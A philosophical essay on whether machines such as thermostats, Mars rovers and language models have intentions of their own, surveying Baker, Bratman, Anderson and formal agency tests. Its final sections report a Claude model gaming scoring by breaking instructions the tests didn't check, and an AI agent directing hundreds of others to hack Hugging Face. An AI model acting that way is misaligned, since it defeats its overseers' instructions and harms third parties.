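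As it stands, this concedes too little to Baker. The sheep farmer already believes that a call from J. Johnson to the bank would save a fortune. He is J. Johnson, but he doesn't telephone, because his beliefs about J. Johnson aren't connected to his own hands. So a machine needs more than a symbol that happens to stand for it. The symbol has to be linked to the machine's own motors, so that "this vehicle should turn left" turns this vehicle's wheels. Engineers can build that link, although Baker would say that the refrigerator has one too.

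Davidson himself found a different gap in his account. Davidson (1978) observed that someone may intend to build a squirrel house without ever building one, trying to build one or doing anything towards it. An account of what makes an action intentional doesn't cover this person, who hasn't acted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson came to accept that such an intention is a state in its own right. Explaining a robot that works out today where it will drive tomorrow requires an account of that state.

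Michael Bratman supplied the best known one. In *Castañeda's Theory of Thought and Action* (2009), he ranks the older theory among the most subtle and thorough of its time, but he was more interested in what intentions do for people who have limited time to think. He treated them as parts of plans. Someone who has decided to catch the nine o'clock train on Friday stops weighing up whether to go. She turns down an invitation to breakfast because it clashes with the train, and starts thinking about how to get to the station. A strong desire to travel would not have these effects, because a desire can keep competing with other desires. Her intention has settled the matter, and it limits what she deliberates about afterwards. She can still change her mind, but normally only if something comes up, such as a strike.

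Computer scientists turned this into a way of writing software. A belief-desire-intention program stores beliefs about its surroundings, goals that may conflict, and the plans it has committed to. It repeatedly updates its beliefs, checks whether the current plan is still possible and worth pursuing, and works out the next step, without comparing all its options again each time. The programmer has to decide how readily the program should reconsider its plans. A delivery robot might never leave the warehouse if it reconsidered its route at every step, but it would keep pushing at a locked door if it never did.

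The list labelled "intentions" does part of the job that Bratman described. It rules out options that conflict with it, and the program has to find ways to carry out what is on it. Unlike McCarthy's stuck heating system, such a program can also detect that a method has failed and try another. The label itself is not evidence of intention, since the programmer could have called the list "list 3".

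### Thog's tree and the toy car

Berkich first objects that Baker's condition is too strict even for people. Suppose Thog the caveman sees a sabre-toothed tiger and scrambles up a tree. Stopping first to think and endorse "I shall climb this tree to avoid the saber-toothed tiger" would take time he doesn't have. Surely he still climbs the tree intentionally.

This complaint is less damaging than it looks. For Castañeda, intending is a disposition, and Baker said that a person can intend to get to a lecture on time without ever putting the intention into words. Thog only has to be capable of the thought. The complaint would be stronger with a second caveman who lacks that capacity, sees the same tiger and climbs the same tree. The same fear and belief about the tree explain both climbs, and it is hard to see what Thog's unused ability adds to the explanation of his.

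Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, reject the second premise. They argue that we can explain actions without citing any first-person thoughts, and give examples they call impersonal action rationalizations. Thog's climb seems a fair candidate, since we can explain it by citing his fear of the tiger and the fact that the branches are out of its reach. This explanation leaves out how Thog knows who is supposed to climb, but he can move only his own limbs, so he may not need to represent whose they are.

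Berkich's second complaint is about the word "programmed". He describes a wind-up toy car that came with a set of plastic disks. Each disk had notches around its edge and turned on a spindle in the middle of the car. When a lever met a notch, it turned the wheels, so whoever cut the notches determined the car's route, and changing the disk changed it. Berkich thinks Baker's argument treats every computer as a more complicated version of this car.

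He then improves the car. One version has an echo-locator on the front and a disk that notches itself in response to obstacles. Another has a destination and adjusts its notches according to whether it is getting closer. A third starts with a collection of disks, throws out any that leave it stuck and uses the others as templates for new ones. In the last version, the disk makes further disks, which may incorporate information the car has gathered about obstacles and paths. All of these correspond to techniques that programmers use. Berkich traces the idea to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1950 that people should build something like a child's mind and educate it, instead of imitating an adult's.

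Berkich says that the cars that breed or write their own disks have, in a sense, no programmer. That is an exaggeration, because somebody decided that a disk that leaves the car stuck is a bad disk. The designer-intent reading starts from the premise that the maker fixed the machine's purpose. The maker of these cars did fix what counts as success, but nobody fixed the notches that determine the route, so the premise is true only of the goal.

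The improved cars answer only part of Baker's argument, which was that no amount of information about some object amounts to information about "me". But an echo-locator registers a wall 30 centimetres ahead, and "ahead" already means ahead of this car. It doesn't report that the wall is 30 centimetres from the car with a particular serial number. Oedipus began with a description and had to work out that it applied to him. Since the car doesn't begin with a description, it may not need the rule that Baker said nobody could write.

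### Whose route across Mars?

Berkich's real-world example is Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that NASA landed on Mars in 2004. Mission control told a rover where to go. The rover built a map of the ground, compared the obstacles and slopes on possible routes, and drove along the route it selected. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth could have steered it around each stone.

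Suppose that the scientists pick out an outcrop and the rover drives to it, passing to the left of a boulder. On all three accounts, the intention to reach the outcrop belongs to the scientists, because they thought "We shall drive to that outcrop", wanted to examine it and had planned the week around it. The rover may also have this intention in Bratman's sense, because the destination limits which routes it considers and requires it to work out how to get there. If so, it took the intention over from the scientists, much as an employee takes over a manager's purposes. But an employee can think an errand pointless and refuse to do it. The rover may stop because the slope is too steep, but it never decides that the outcrop isn't worth seeing.

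Going left of the boulder is different, because the scientists may not have known the boulder was there. They did intend the rover to take whatever route its software rated best, as a defender of the designer-intent reading can point out, but this means they intended the rover to choose the route. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to take the quickest way to the station doesn't intend to go down Mill Lane, even if that is the quickest way. So if anyone intended to pass the boulder on the left, it was the rover.

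Whether the rover intended to go left depends on the account of intention. On Baker's 1981 account it did not, because it never thought "I shall go left", and so nobody intended that particular route. The rover comes closer to meeting Davidson's conditions. It has a goal that plays the part of a pro-attitude, and a map on which turning left leads to the outcrop, and together these cause it to turn left. The rover can even fail his last condition. If it rates the left-hand route best, and the calculation overheats a circuit and jams the steering to the left, it goes left because it rated left best, but in the wrong way, much as Smith got to England. On Bratman's account, the answer depends on what the rover does next. If it forgets its route and chooses afresh every few centimetres, it has no plan in his sense. If it keeps to the route, fits its later choices around it and reconsiders only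 when it meets something unexpected, the route is working as an intention.

The turning of the wheels hardly needs a separate intention. People don't separately intend each movement of the knee when they walk to the shops. The engineers intended a certain signal to turn a certain wheel, which is why it does. But they had no view about whether the left front wheel should turn at 10:42 on a given morning. It turned then because the rover was going around a boulder, so any intention behind the movement is the intention to take that route.

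Berkich calls the rovers' intention-formation "of the crudest sort" and says that it has yet to be shown that a computer can have beliefs and pro-attitudes at all. Davidson would have granted them less, since he denied that even animals have beliefs. But someone who denies the rover an intention because it has no beliefs is no longer relying on the fact that NASA built it.

### Baker's second thoughts

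Baker later divided the first-person perspective into two stages. In *Human Persons as Social Entities*, she describes the rudimentary stage as a capacity for intentional behaviour that requires consciousness but no concepts. Human infants and many other mammals have it. The robust stage is the ability to conceive of oneself as oneself, which she had required of agents in 1981.

People who reach the robust stage can rank their goals, resolve conflicts between them and take responsibility for what they do. This stage requires a concept of oneself, and Baker thought that concepts require a language and a language requires a community. She imagined a Robinson Crusoe who has always been alone and has never spoken. He points at a shark and says "shark", then points at a dolphin and says "shark" again. Without other speakers, nothing determines whether he has mistaken the dolphin for a shark or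 correctly used a word that covers both.

A dog can do none of this, but it still digs up its bone. Berkich quotes Baker's version of its reasoning: "Want bone; bone is buried over there; so, dig over there." The dog reasons about everything in relation to its own position, so it doesn't need to think of itself as "I". In 1981 Baker said that dogs do things intentionally in some sense, but denied that they were full agents. She later recognised a minimal kind of agency that goes with the rudimentary stage.

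This removes much of the original case against the rover. Its reasoning could go "Outcrop is over there; boulder in the way; so, turn left", and like the dog, it is at the centre of its map. On Baker's later view, the difference is that the dog is conscious. That may well be a good reason to deny the rover even minimal agency, but it doesn't depend on the Oedipus example, and the point that no rule leads from descriptions to "I" no longer supports the case against the rover. Berkich adds that a machine couldn't have even a modest kind of intention if programming were as limited as Baker once thought, so he also needs the toy cars.

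Baker's boundary between the stages has critics too. Berkich objects that she never explains how children cross it, though they do so easily. In *Introduction*, a survey of papers on Baker's work, Reichlin reports that Gaetano Albergo argues that pretend play shows a primitive self-consciousness in children who cannot yet talk, which would make language less important than Baker thought. Michael Pauen, in the same collection, treats the ability to recognise oneself as developing by degrees. None of this directly supports the case for a rover, because the children are conscious throughout.

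In a paper that Berkich cites, Baker wrote that being made for a purpose is no "ontological deficiency", and she expected technology to blur the line between artifacts and natural objects. One of her examples was a kind of computer program that mutates, reproduces and competes with others like it. Baker (2008), in *What does it mean to be one of us?*, also considers domestic robots while spelling out the philosopher Jan Bransen's view that responsible agents are those who can give one another reasons and ask for them. She wrote that if robots could someday do this, we should include them.

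### Robby and the two translators

If the rover's problem is that it isn't conscious, someone should explain why consciousness matters to having a goal. Anderson (2012), in *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, tries to explain this with a robot called Robby. By stipulation, Robby is not conscious but meets every condition of what Anderson calls functional intentionality. On this popular view, a system believes something if one of its states represents that thing and functions as a belief in the system as a whole.

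In 2050 a man named John, who supports a family of 25, spends his fortune on building the robot Robby to mine a rare medicinal compound, C1, on a distant planet. Ordinary sensors would not work in the planet's atmosphere, so Robby has special ones. Some years later the price of C1 collapses. By luck, the same sensors can detect an industrial solvent, C2, on a second planet. There Robby announces that about 4 kilograms of C1 lie between half and three-quarters of a metre down, but it makes this announcement only when 40 pounds of C2 lie between 50 and 75 feet down.

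John fixes this with two cheap translation modules. One sits between Robby's language system and its voice, where it changes "C1" to "C2" and corrects the quantities. The other sits behind the microphones and changes "C2" back to "C1". Robby's central system still produces sentences about wanting to extract C1 to give the world a good medicine. Everyone else hears that Robby wants C2 as a solvent, which matches what it digs up.

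What Robby wants now depends on whether the modules are part of it. If they are, it says it wants C2 and acts accordingly. If they are external devices that John has attached, it wants C1 and he is deceiving it. Anderson calls this the composition problem, and argues that any choice based on how the parts function would be arbitrary.

He contrasts Robby with a neighbour, Sally. A kidnapper takes her to an alien planet, where her senses malfunction in a way that makes her believe she is at home growing flowers when she is really mining C2. Translators in her brain adjust her speech to match. Nobody would say that she now wants to mine C2. If she found out after fifty years, she would protest that she had thought she was raising plants, and she would be right. Anderson explains this by saying that how we interpret Sally matters to her, and she matters to us. He concludes that only something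 that deserves moral concern can have genuine beliefs and desires. He thinks deserving such concern probably depends on consciousness, though he leaves room for some other source of value.

If he is right, a machine can't have intentions of its own in any sense unless things can go well or badly for it. A trustee whose own intentions serve only an orphan's good is not a counterexample, because his own life can still go badly.

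A functionalist has a fairly good answer about the modules. They affect only Robby's communication with people, so it would find and dig up the same stuff without them. That is a reason not to count them as part of what forms Robby's plans. But it doesn't settle whether Robby's central state is about C1 or C2, and the same problem arises for the vending machine in Panama. Some philosophers would say the state's meaning shifts once Robby has been on the second planet long enough. Anderson asks how long that is, and doubts that anyone can say without appealing to what John finds convenient.

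But Sally's consciousness doesn't obviously settle the matter for her either. Her experiences are just like those of a woman who is growing flowers, and in her present surroundings C2 produces them. We know that she means plants partly because she spent her earlier life among them and would object if she learned the truth. John could give a robot a similar history and a similar response. Robby has already spent years mining C1, and its software could make it abandon a site when an independent test shows that the material isn't C1. Sally would also be protesting a wrong done to her, which Robby presumably would not. That makes her intentions more important than Robby's, but not clearly more definite.

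Anderson has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on his theory. Suppose Robby has genuine intentions but isn't conscious. John must either use the modules to thwart those intentions or let 25 relatives lose their home, and few people would hesitate to thwart them. Anderson expects that we would treat such robots more like thermostats than like people, and that no one would much care that they had intentions. This is a plausible prediction about sympathy. But if an independent test on the second planet sent Robby in search of real C1, John would have to care about what it was trying to find, at least to work out where it had gone.

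## Formal tests that separate agents from mechanisms

To find Robby after it left its site, John would have to infer from its movements what it was looking for. People often make such guesses, but they rarely say how much evidence a guess needs, or when they should stop explaining behaviour by goals and look for a mechanism instead. Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists have proposed precise rules for this. Three of the proposals classify a falling stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program differently, largely because they differ on whether it matters what a thing would have done in other circumstances.

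### Which description is cheaper?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing the same behaviour. A "device" description gives the output for each input directly, as in "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating". An "agent" description names a goal, such as keeping the temperature close to the setting, and leaves the outputs to follow from it. An observer records what goes in and what comes out, and then calculates the probability that the system is an agent:

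P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_d(y | x) + M_g(y | x))

Here x stands for all the inputs so far and y for all the outputs. M_g(y | x) is the probability that the agent descriptions, taken together, gave to those outputs in view of those inputs. M_d(y | x) is the same thing for the device descriptions. The observer begins by thinking agents and devices equally likely, so the starting probabilities cancel out. Each M is a weighted sum:

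M_d(y | x) = the sum, over all devices d, of w_d × d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = the sum, over all goals u, of w_u × π_u(y | x)

The term d(y | x) is the probability that device description d assigns to the outputs. The term π_u(y | x) is their probability if the system pursues goal u and usually, but not always, takes the best action for it. The weights w_d and w_u measure how plausible each description is before the observer has seen anything. In the most general version, w_d = 2^(−ℓ_d), where ℓ_d is the description's length in bits when written as a computer program. Each extra bit halves the weight, which favours simple descriptions. Goals can be weighted in the same way.

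The figures in the following table are illustrative, not measurements. A description's score is its length plus a penalty for whatever it fails to predict. The penalty is one bit if the description assigned a probability of one half to what happened, two bits if it assigned a quarter, and so on. The description with the lowest score usually makes up most of each sum, so the odds are roughly 2 to the power of the difference in scores.

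| System | Cheapest device description | Cheapest agent description | Odds, agent to device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | 50 bits | 70 bits | 1 to about a million |
| Thermostat | 30 bits | 31 bits | 1 to 2 |
| Go program, over 200 moves | 1,620 bits | 900 bits | 2^720 to 1 |

"It wants to reach the ground" is a short description of a stone, but the observer must add something to explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws give the path directly. For the thermostat, a description by design and a description by beliefs and goals are about equally simple, and Orseau and colleagues place it on a "knife edge". It lies in the gray zone, the range of systems that both descriptions fit about equally well. Watching it for longer won't help an observer choose between them as long as both predict the same switching.

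The Go player in their example is the part of DeepMind's program AlphaGo that picks a move from the current position without looking ahead. A list of all its internal weights would predict every move, but suppose the list takes 100,000 bits. "It plays any legal move at random" takes only 20 bits, but if there are 256 legal moves each time, it needs 8 more bits to specify each move, or 1,620 bits in total over 200 moves. "It wants to win" might take 300 bits, including a definition of winning, plus 3 bits a move to specify which of several good moves the program chooses. That total is 900 bits, the smallest of the three, so a system that merely reacts to the board can still look strongly like an agent.

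Orseau and colleagues tested the formula on a triangle moving around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the formula strongly favoured a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. In one run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, but the formula still favoured an agent because that balloon was so hard to reach. In another run it headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An observer would conclude that it was an agent if they allowed for changes of goal, but a device if they assumed a single fixed goal.

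The result also depends on the language the observer uses to write the descriptions. If that language had a short expression for "keep close to", the thermostat's agent description might shrink to 28 bits, and the odds would become 4 to 1 in favour of an agent. A few bits are enough to decide the result for the thermostat, but not for the Go program.

Another problem is that a device can be a program that takes any goal and works out the best action. If this program is 100 bits long, the Go player's shortest device description falls from 1,620 bits to 1,000, and the odds in favor of its being an agent fall to 2^100 to 1. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length, which gives such a program a large penalty. But agent descriptions get no penalty for their calculations, so now everything may look like an agent. One remedy they propose is to double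 the penalty for the length of a goal. The thermostat's 31 bits would then become 62. Ignoring the small penalty for its computing time, the odds against its being an agent would go from 2 to 1 to about 4 billion to 1, though the thermostat itself hasn't changed.

Orseau and colleagues set aside the design stance in a footnote, so their test compares describing a system by a goal with describing it as a mechanism. It leaves out the description "a mechanism that somebody built to serve a goal." A defender of the designer-intent reading can therefore accept every number in the table and say that "it wants to win" describes the Go program so well because its makers trained it to win.

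### A heater that cools the room

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that the measure might count a rock as an agent if it happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would reduce the flow of water as well as any valve could, and the measure considers only what a system actually does. In their view, the rock is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider. They also point out that a system with a single yes-or-no choice gives the observer almost nothing to compress.

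Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule that links what a system observes to what it does. Their test differs from McCarthy's definition of deliberate action, which depends on whether a machine's output would change if its intentions did.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes where it meant to go only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and is otherwise on the left. Setting off right gives the mouse a 70% chance of cheese (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and setting off left gives it 30%. The mouse should set off left instead if someone makes the ice so bad that it slides the wrong way 75% of the time, or if the ice stays the same and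 the cheese is usually on the left.

An experimenter can represent this as a graph with arrows from the mouse's choice to its position and from its position to whether it gets the cheese. A second layer has a point for the rule that governs each variable, namely the mouse's policy, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual place of the cheese. The experimenter changes one rule at a time, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and draws an arrow from that rule to any other rule that changes in response. The mouse's policy gets arrows from the ice and the cheese.

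The method then cuts connections to separate ends from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so the ice mattered only as a means. The method labels something a decision if its rule adapts for the sake of its consequences, and a goal if the agent responds to it for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues prove that the method identifies decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available policy. When the assumptions fail, the method can find agents or goals that aren't there.

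Suppose an electrician rewires a heater so that "on" cools the room. The room is at 18 degrees and the thermostat is set to 20, so it turns the heater on. The room falls to 17 degrees and then 16, but the thermostat keeps the heater on. Because its policy doesn't adapt, the thermostat by itself is not an agent on this definition. The falling stone is not an agent either, because it would take the same path whatever the consequences of landing.

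If the rules of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, the AlphaGo network would go on surrounding territory unless someone retrained it. A chess program that read the rules from a file and searched ahead would change its play as soon as it had a file with the new rules. The device-and-agent measure could rate both as strongly agent-like, but only the chess program would pass the adaptation test without its makers' help.

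Kenton and colleagues add that designers who had known about the rewired heater would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat's policy therefore does adapt if we include the process that created it, and they conclude that the thermostat and this process together are an agent. They likewise count the process of training a program as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because it no longer learns. They consider it an important insight that simple agents "derive much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them".

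The definition therefore counts an ordinary thermostat and its designers, taken together, as an agent. This is probably the best support for the designer-intent reading among the formal proposals. But the thermostat contributes nothing to the adaptation, since the designers would learn about the heater and design a new circuit. We could just as well say that the designers are the agent and the thermostat is their tool. The definition identifies adaptive behaviour but gives no way to determine how much each contributor is responsible for it.

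A creation process need not have purposes either. Natural selection has none, but if light had harmed plants, ivies would presumably have evolved to grow away from it. An ivy together with natural selection therefore passes the test in the same way as a thermostat together with its designer.

An engineer could also easily build a thermostat that passed the test on its own. A few lines of code would let it check the temperature ten minutes after turning the heater on and swap its signals if the room had got colder. After the rewiring, it would make one mistake and then warm the room. Hardly anyone would say that those lines gave the thermostat an intention. The same engineer could have built both thermostats and given them the same goal, so having a maker doesn't explain why the ordinary one fails.

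Two of the same researchers later helped develop a measure that gives a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) calculate how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. One that always does scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options.

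A thermostat that always turns on the heat when the room is too cold would also score 0.69 for those choices. After the rewiring it would always make the wrong choice but still score 0.69, because the measure gives the same score for reliably defeating a goal as for reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that they could make such scores negative, and suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones. The device-and-agent measure has the same problem with the rewired thermostat, since "it wants the room as far as possible from 20 degrees" is about as short as the original description, even though nobody gave the thermostat that goal.

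### As if it wanted a warm room

Some writers count thermostats as agents, while others, including Dretske, say that they only behave like agents in some ways. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) leave that dispute open in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They want to describe exactly how a thermostat behaves like an agent, even if the sceptics are right that it lacks something important.

In one formal approach, a theorist knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The theorist invents an environment that receives the system's outputs, sends back inputs and may register a success at each step. This "teleo-environment" represents both the system's supposed beliefs and its supposed goal. If no other policy would have a better chance of at least one success in it, the theorist can consistently describe the system as having those beliefs and that goal.

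For the thermostat, the theorist could invent a room that warms when the heater is on and cools when it is off. Each minute near 20 degrees could carry a small chance of success, so the best policy would be to keep the room there. The thermostat then behaves as if it believed the heater warms the room and wanted the room at 20 degrees.

The invented world doesn't have to match the real one. After the rewiring, the theorist can keep the same description and say that the thermostat is acting sensibly on a false belief about the heater, much as the thermostat with a candle under it seemed to have a false belief about the room. But the theorist could also invent a room that the heater cools, where success is possible whenever the temperature is far from 20 degrees. The thermostat's behaviour fits both descriptions, because a change in the supposed goal can offset a change in the supposed belief.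 Most people would choose the first description because they know what thermostats are for, but the theory doesn't use that knowledge.

McCarthy wanted the beliefs we ascribe to a machine to change reasonably over time. McGregor and colleagues prove a version of this. If a policy is best for an invented world, then after the next input and output it is best for an updated version of that world. The update follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, with the added assumption that no success has yet occurred.

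In their example, a system's first step leads to place X 90% of the time and to place Y otherwise, and the system can't tell which place it has reached. If it is in X, it has already succeeded, and action A would only bring a second success. If it is in Y, it has not yet succeeded and needs action B to do so. Since one success is enough, the system should choose B. It then acts as if it were sure it was in Y, although it is probably in X.

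McGregor and colleagues also prove that any system without randomness is the unique best solution to some invented problem. The theorist only has to invent a world in which any other behaviour makes success permanently impossible. A falling stone therefore behaves as if it believed that leaving its parabola would make success impossible. The proof also applies to the thermostat and to a Go program without randomness. Their technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says that their work calls into question whether anyone can tell agents from non-agents by behaviour.

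McGregor and colleagues present this theorem as a challenge to the approach of Orseau and colleagues, but there is a fairly good reply. To state the stone's strange goal, the theorist has to spell out everything the stone does, which takes about as long as describing it as a device. The theorem shows that every such system can be described as an agent, but not that every such system has a short description of that kind. McGregor and colleagues admit that their theory can't yet rank the descriptions it allows, and they doubt that the trivial ones would be of much use.

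### Where the system ends

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on the observer's choices. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. Observers can draw a thermostat's boundary in several places. They can count any change in its output as adaptation, or say that it never adapts because it always follows the same rule. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.

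Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their examples, a black hole replaces the mouse's cheese. The mouse falls in whichever way it goes, so random wandering looks the same as perfect pursuit. They also ask whether a mouse that goes to the cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. Its behaviour in a simple maze may fit all three.

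These arguments show that the answer depends on what we count as the system and which change we ask about. Once we agree that the system is the box on the wall, and that we are asking whether it would adapt to the rewired heater, everyone should get the same answer, just as everyone who uses the same frame of reference should measure the same speed. But people who argue about whose purpose a thermostat serves disagree partly about whether to include the designer, and we have to settle that before we can apply the tests.

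In a comment on *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), an online summary of Dennett's view, Chris Leong describes a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet controls it. Suppose the ball rolls through a maze to the exit while somebody moves the magnet under the table. Anyone who applied the device-and-agent measure to the ball alone would probably find an agent that wants to reach the exit. If someone moved the exit and told the person with the magnet, the ball would take a new route, so it would seem to pass the adaptation test too.

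Kenton and colleagues explain that this happens when a model leaves out a real decision, because their method then labels the decision's immediate effects as decisions. The method labels the ball's movements as decisions if the model omits the person's hand, but once the hand is added, it labels the hand's movements as decisions and the ball's movements as their effects.

In a model that allows for redesign but leaves out the engineer's choice of design, the thermostat's switching is a decision. If we add the engineer's choice, that becomes the decision, and the switching just follows from it. The goal also depends on what the model includes. If the model stops at the room's temperature, temperature is the goal. If we add the householder's comfort, and engineers would stop caring about temperature once it no longer affected comfort, temperature becomes only a means. So whether the purpose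 counts as the designer's depends on whether we include the designer in the model.

Unlike the ball, which stops when the person lets go of the magnet, a thermostat can keep working for years after its engineer has died. That is a reason to give the thermostat more credit than the ball, but not much more, because the engineer arranged in advance how it would respond.

The method also has trouble when a person and a machine have the same goal. If a robot helps a human and has exactly the human's goal, Kenton and colleagues' method assigns all the decisions to a single agent, which they recognise as a mistake and hope to correct. But most machines that work properly have a goal that matches somebody else's, and these are the cases in which people disagree most about whether the machine has a goal of its own.

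### Shah's objection

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in another comment on the summary by jbkjr. The summary recommended asking how well the intentional stance predicts an AI system, instead of whether the system "is" an agent. Shah mostly agreed, but thought that this left a gap in arguments about the dangers of AI. People who make those arguments predict that a system will do something new and disastrous because it pursues the wrong goal. If having a goal just means that the intentional stance predicts the system reliably, we still have to ask "why is its behavior reliably predictable by the intentional strategy?" We can't tell from successful predictions in familiar situations whether the next one will succeed in an unfamiliar situation. According to Shah, we also need something such as details of how the system works or evidence about what its training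 tends to produce.

Before the rewiring, the ordinary thermostat and the one that checks its results could have identical records, and "it wants the room warm" would predict the behavior of both perfectly. After the rewiring, the ordinary thermostat freezes the house and the other warms it. An engineer could have predicted this difference from the two circuit diagrams, but not from the original ascription.

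In reply, jbkjr said that we could also require an ascription of goals to predict behavior correctly in new situations. That would take further assumptions about how the system works inside, but the intentional stance would still explain what we mean by calling it an agent. Shah agreed. This seems right, though it means that we need to study mechanisms as well as apply the formal tests. Even the adaptation test, which does cover new situations, shows only that a policy would change, not what in the system would change it.

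*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that detecting agency requires knowing what a system could do under different conditions, as well as observing what it does. Even that may not be enough. Modern thermostats respond to how far the room is from the set temperature, how long it has been off and how fast the temperature is changing, and some accounts based on what a system can do would count the more complex ones as agents. The paper takes this as evidence that behavioural capacity alone can't define agency. Better temperature control also gives us no new reason to think that the goal now belongs to the thermostat rather than the engineer.

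The mathematician Lionel Levine thinks "goal" and "belief" still need precise definitions. In *Math for AI safety* (2026), he says it is an "old reflex" to object that software can't have goals because the goal belongs solely to the human operator. He thinks the reflex is right about calculators but increasingly unhelpful for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine also cites a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Another AI agent, not a human, had given them the goal.

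If so, the goal did not belong to a human operator. But it could still have belonged only to the first AI agent, with the others serving as its tools. We could investigate this by repeating the episode in a simulation, changing it so that hacking the site no longer achieved anything, and telling all the agents about the change. If the others carried on until the first one told them to stop, we would have some reason to say that the goal had remained the first agent's. If they gave up or found another way in without being told to, it would be harder to describe them as tools.

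## Language models, which are trained rather than written

AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face run on language models, and nobody wrote the rules that a language model follows. A heating engineer can point to the connection that makes a thermostat turn on the heating and say who put it there and why, but the people who build a language model can't do that for most of what it does. So it is no longer obvious what it means for the maker to have set the machine's purpose, as the designer-intent reading holds.

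### From text to behaviour

A language model is a neural network made up of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text will continue. Its developers start with random weights and an enormous collection of text. The network predicts the next word or piece of a word in a passage, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text plausibly.

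The developers then train the model to be useful. They may pay people to rate its answers, and adjust the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which they set the model tasks such as repairing a faulty program, score the results automatically, and adjust the weights to favour whatever led to high scores. Whoever uses the model then gives it instructions in ordinary language, and often tools such as a web browser.

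People choose the text, tasks and scoring used to train a language model, but not the resulting weights. Developers can influence the weights only through examples and scores, which don't capture everything the developers intend.

In some cases there may have been no settled intention to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes a test in which annotators rated the harmfulness of three pairs of requests. The requests in each pair asked for the same thing in different words, but the wording affected the ratings. The phrase "ignoring alarms", for example, may stand out more than "suppressing shutdown mechanisms". The paper concludes that the annotators formed their judgements on the spot. Because they had no settled view of these requests, a model trained on such ratings can't learn one from them.

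Automatic scoring can fail to capture what a task's designer intended, even when the intention was clear. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Its researchers had searched the training records of one model, Claude Mythos 5, for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. In 42% of those episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check. In one, it decided that restarting a program was technically a violation but went ahead because the scoring checked only the final state of a file. Whoever set that task presumably wanted the model to obey the instruction, but the scoring didn't check whether it had.

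### Is training the designer?

A defender of the designer-intent reading can reply that training is the designer. Training led the model to answer French questions in French, much as an engineer built the thermostat so that cold closes its switch. In Dretske's terms, training is the structuring cause of the model's behavior. It also works by a kind of selection. A pattern in the weights survives because it reduced errors or raised scores, much as a tree has roots because its ancestors' roots took up water. We can therefore ask what the pattern is for without asking what any developer intended.

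But an algorithm that adjusts numbers doesn't want anything, so if a purpose belongs to whoever fixed it, and training fixed the model's purposes, then they belong to nobody, just as the ivy's did when natural selection was the designer. To find an owner, the defender has to go back to the people who set up the training, who are more like breeders than engineers. Suppose a shepherd who wants a dog that herds breeds from the best herders and ends up with one that also chases bicycles. The chasing comes from the same disposition as the herding, but it would be odd to say that the dog is carrying out the shepherd's purpose when it chases a cyclist.

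Training can work against the developers' wishes. If a model gets high scores by guessing what the answer key says, training will favour guessing. On the proper-function account, the function of that habit is then to get high scores, though no person wanted it. But training doesn't seem to have favoured Mythos 5's habit of arguing around constraints overall. Anthropic found that the share of training episodes in which it did this fell from 3.4% early in reinforcement learning to 2.0% late. Some of what a model does may be a side effect that its developers didn't want and training didn't select, like the cracks that tree roots make in pavements.

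Calling training the designer raises another problem for the defender. Dretske thought that a machine could acquire meanings of its own by learning, and adjusting weights in response to rewards looks quite like the learning he described. If it counts as that kind of learning, the process that was supposed to explain away the model's purposes is also how the model acquired meanings that nobody gave it.

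### Explanations that need an agent

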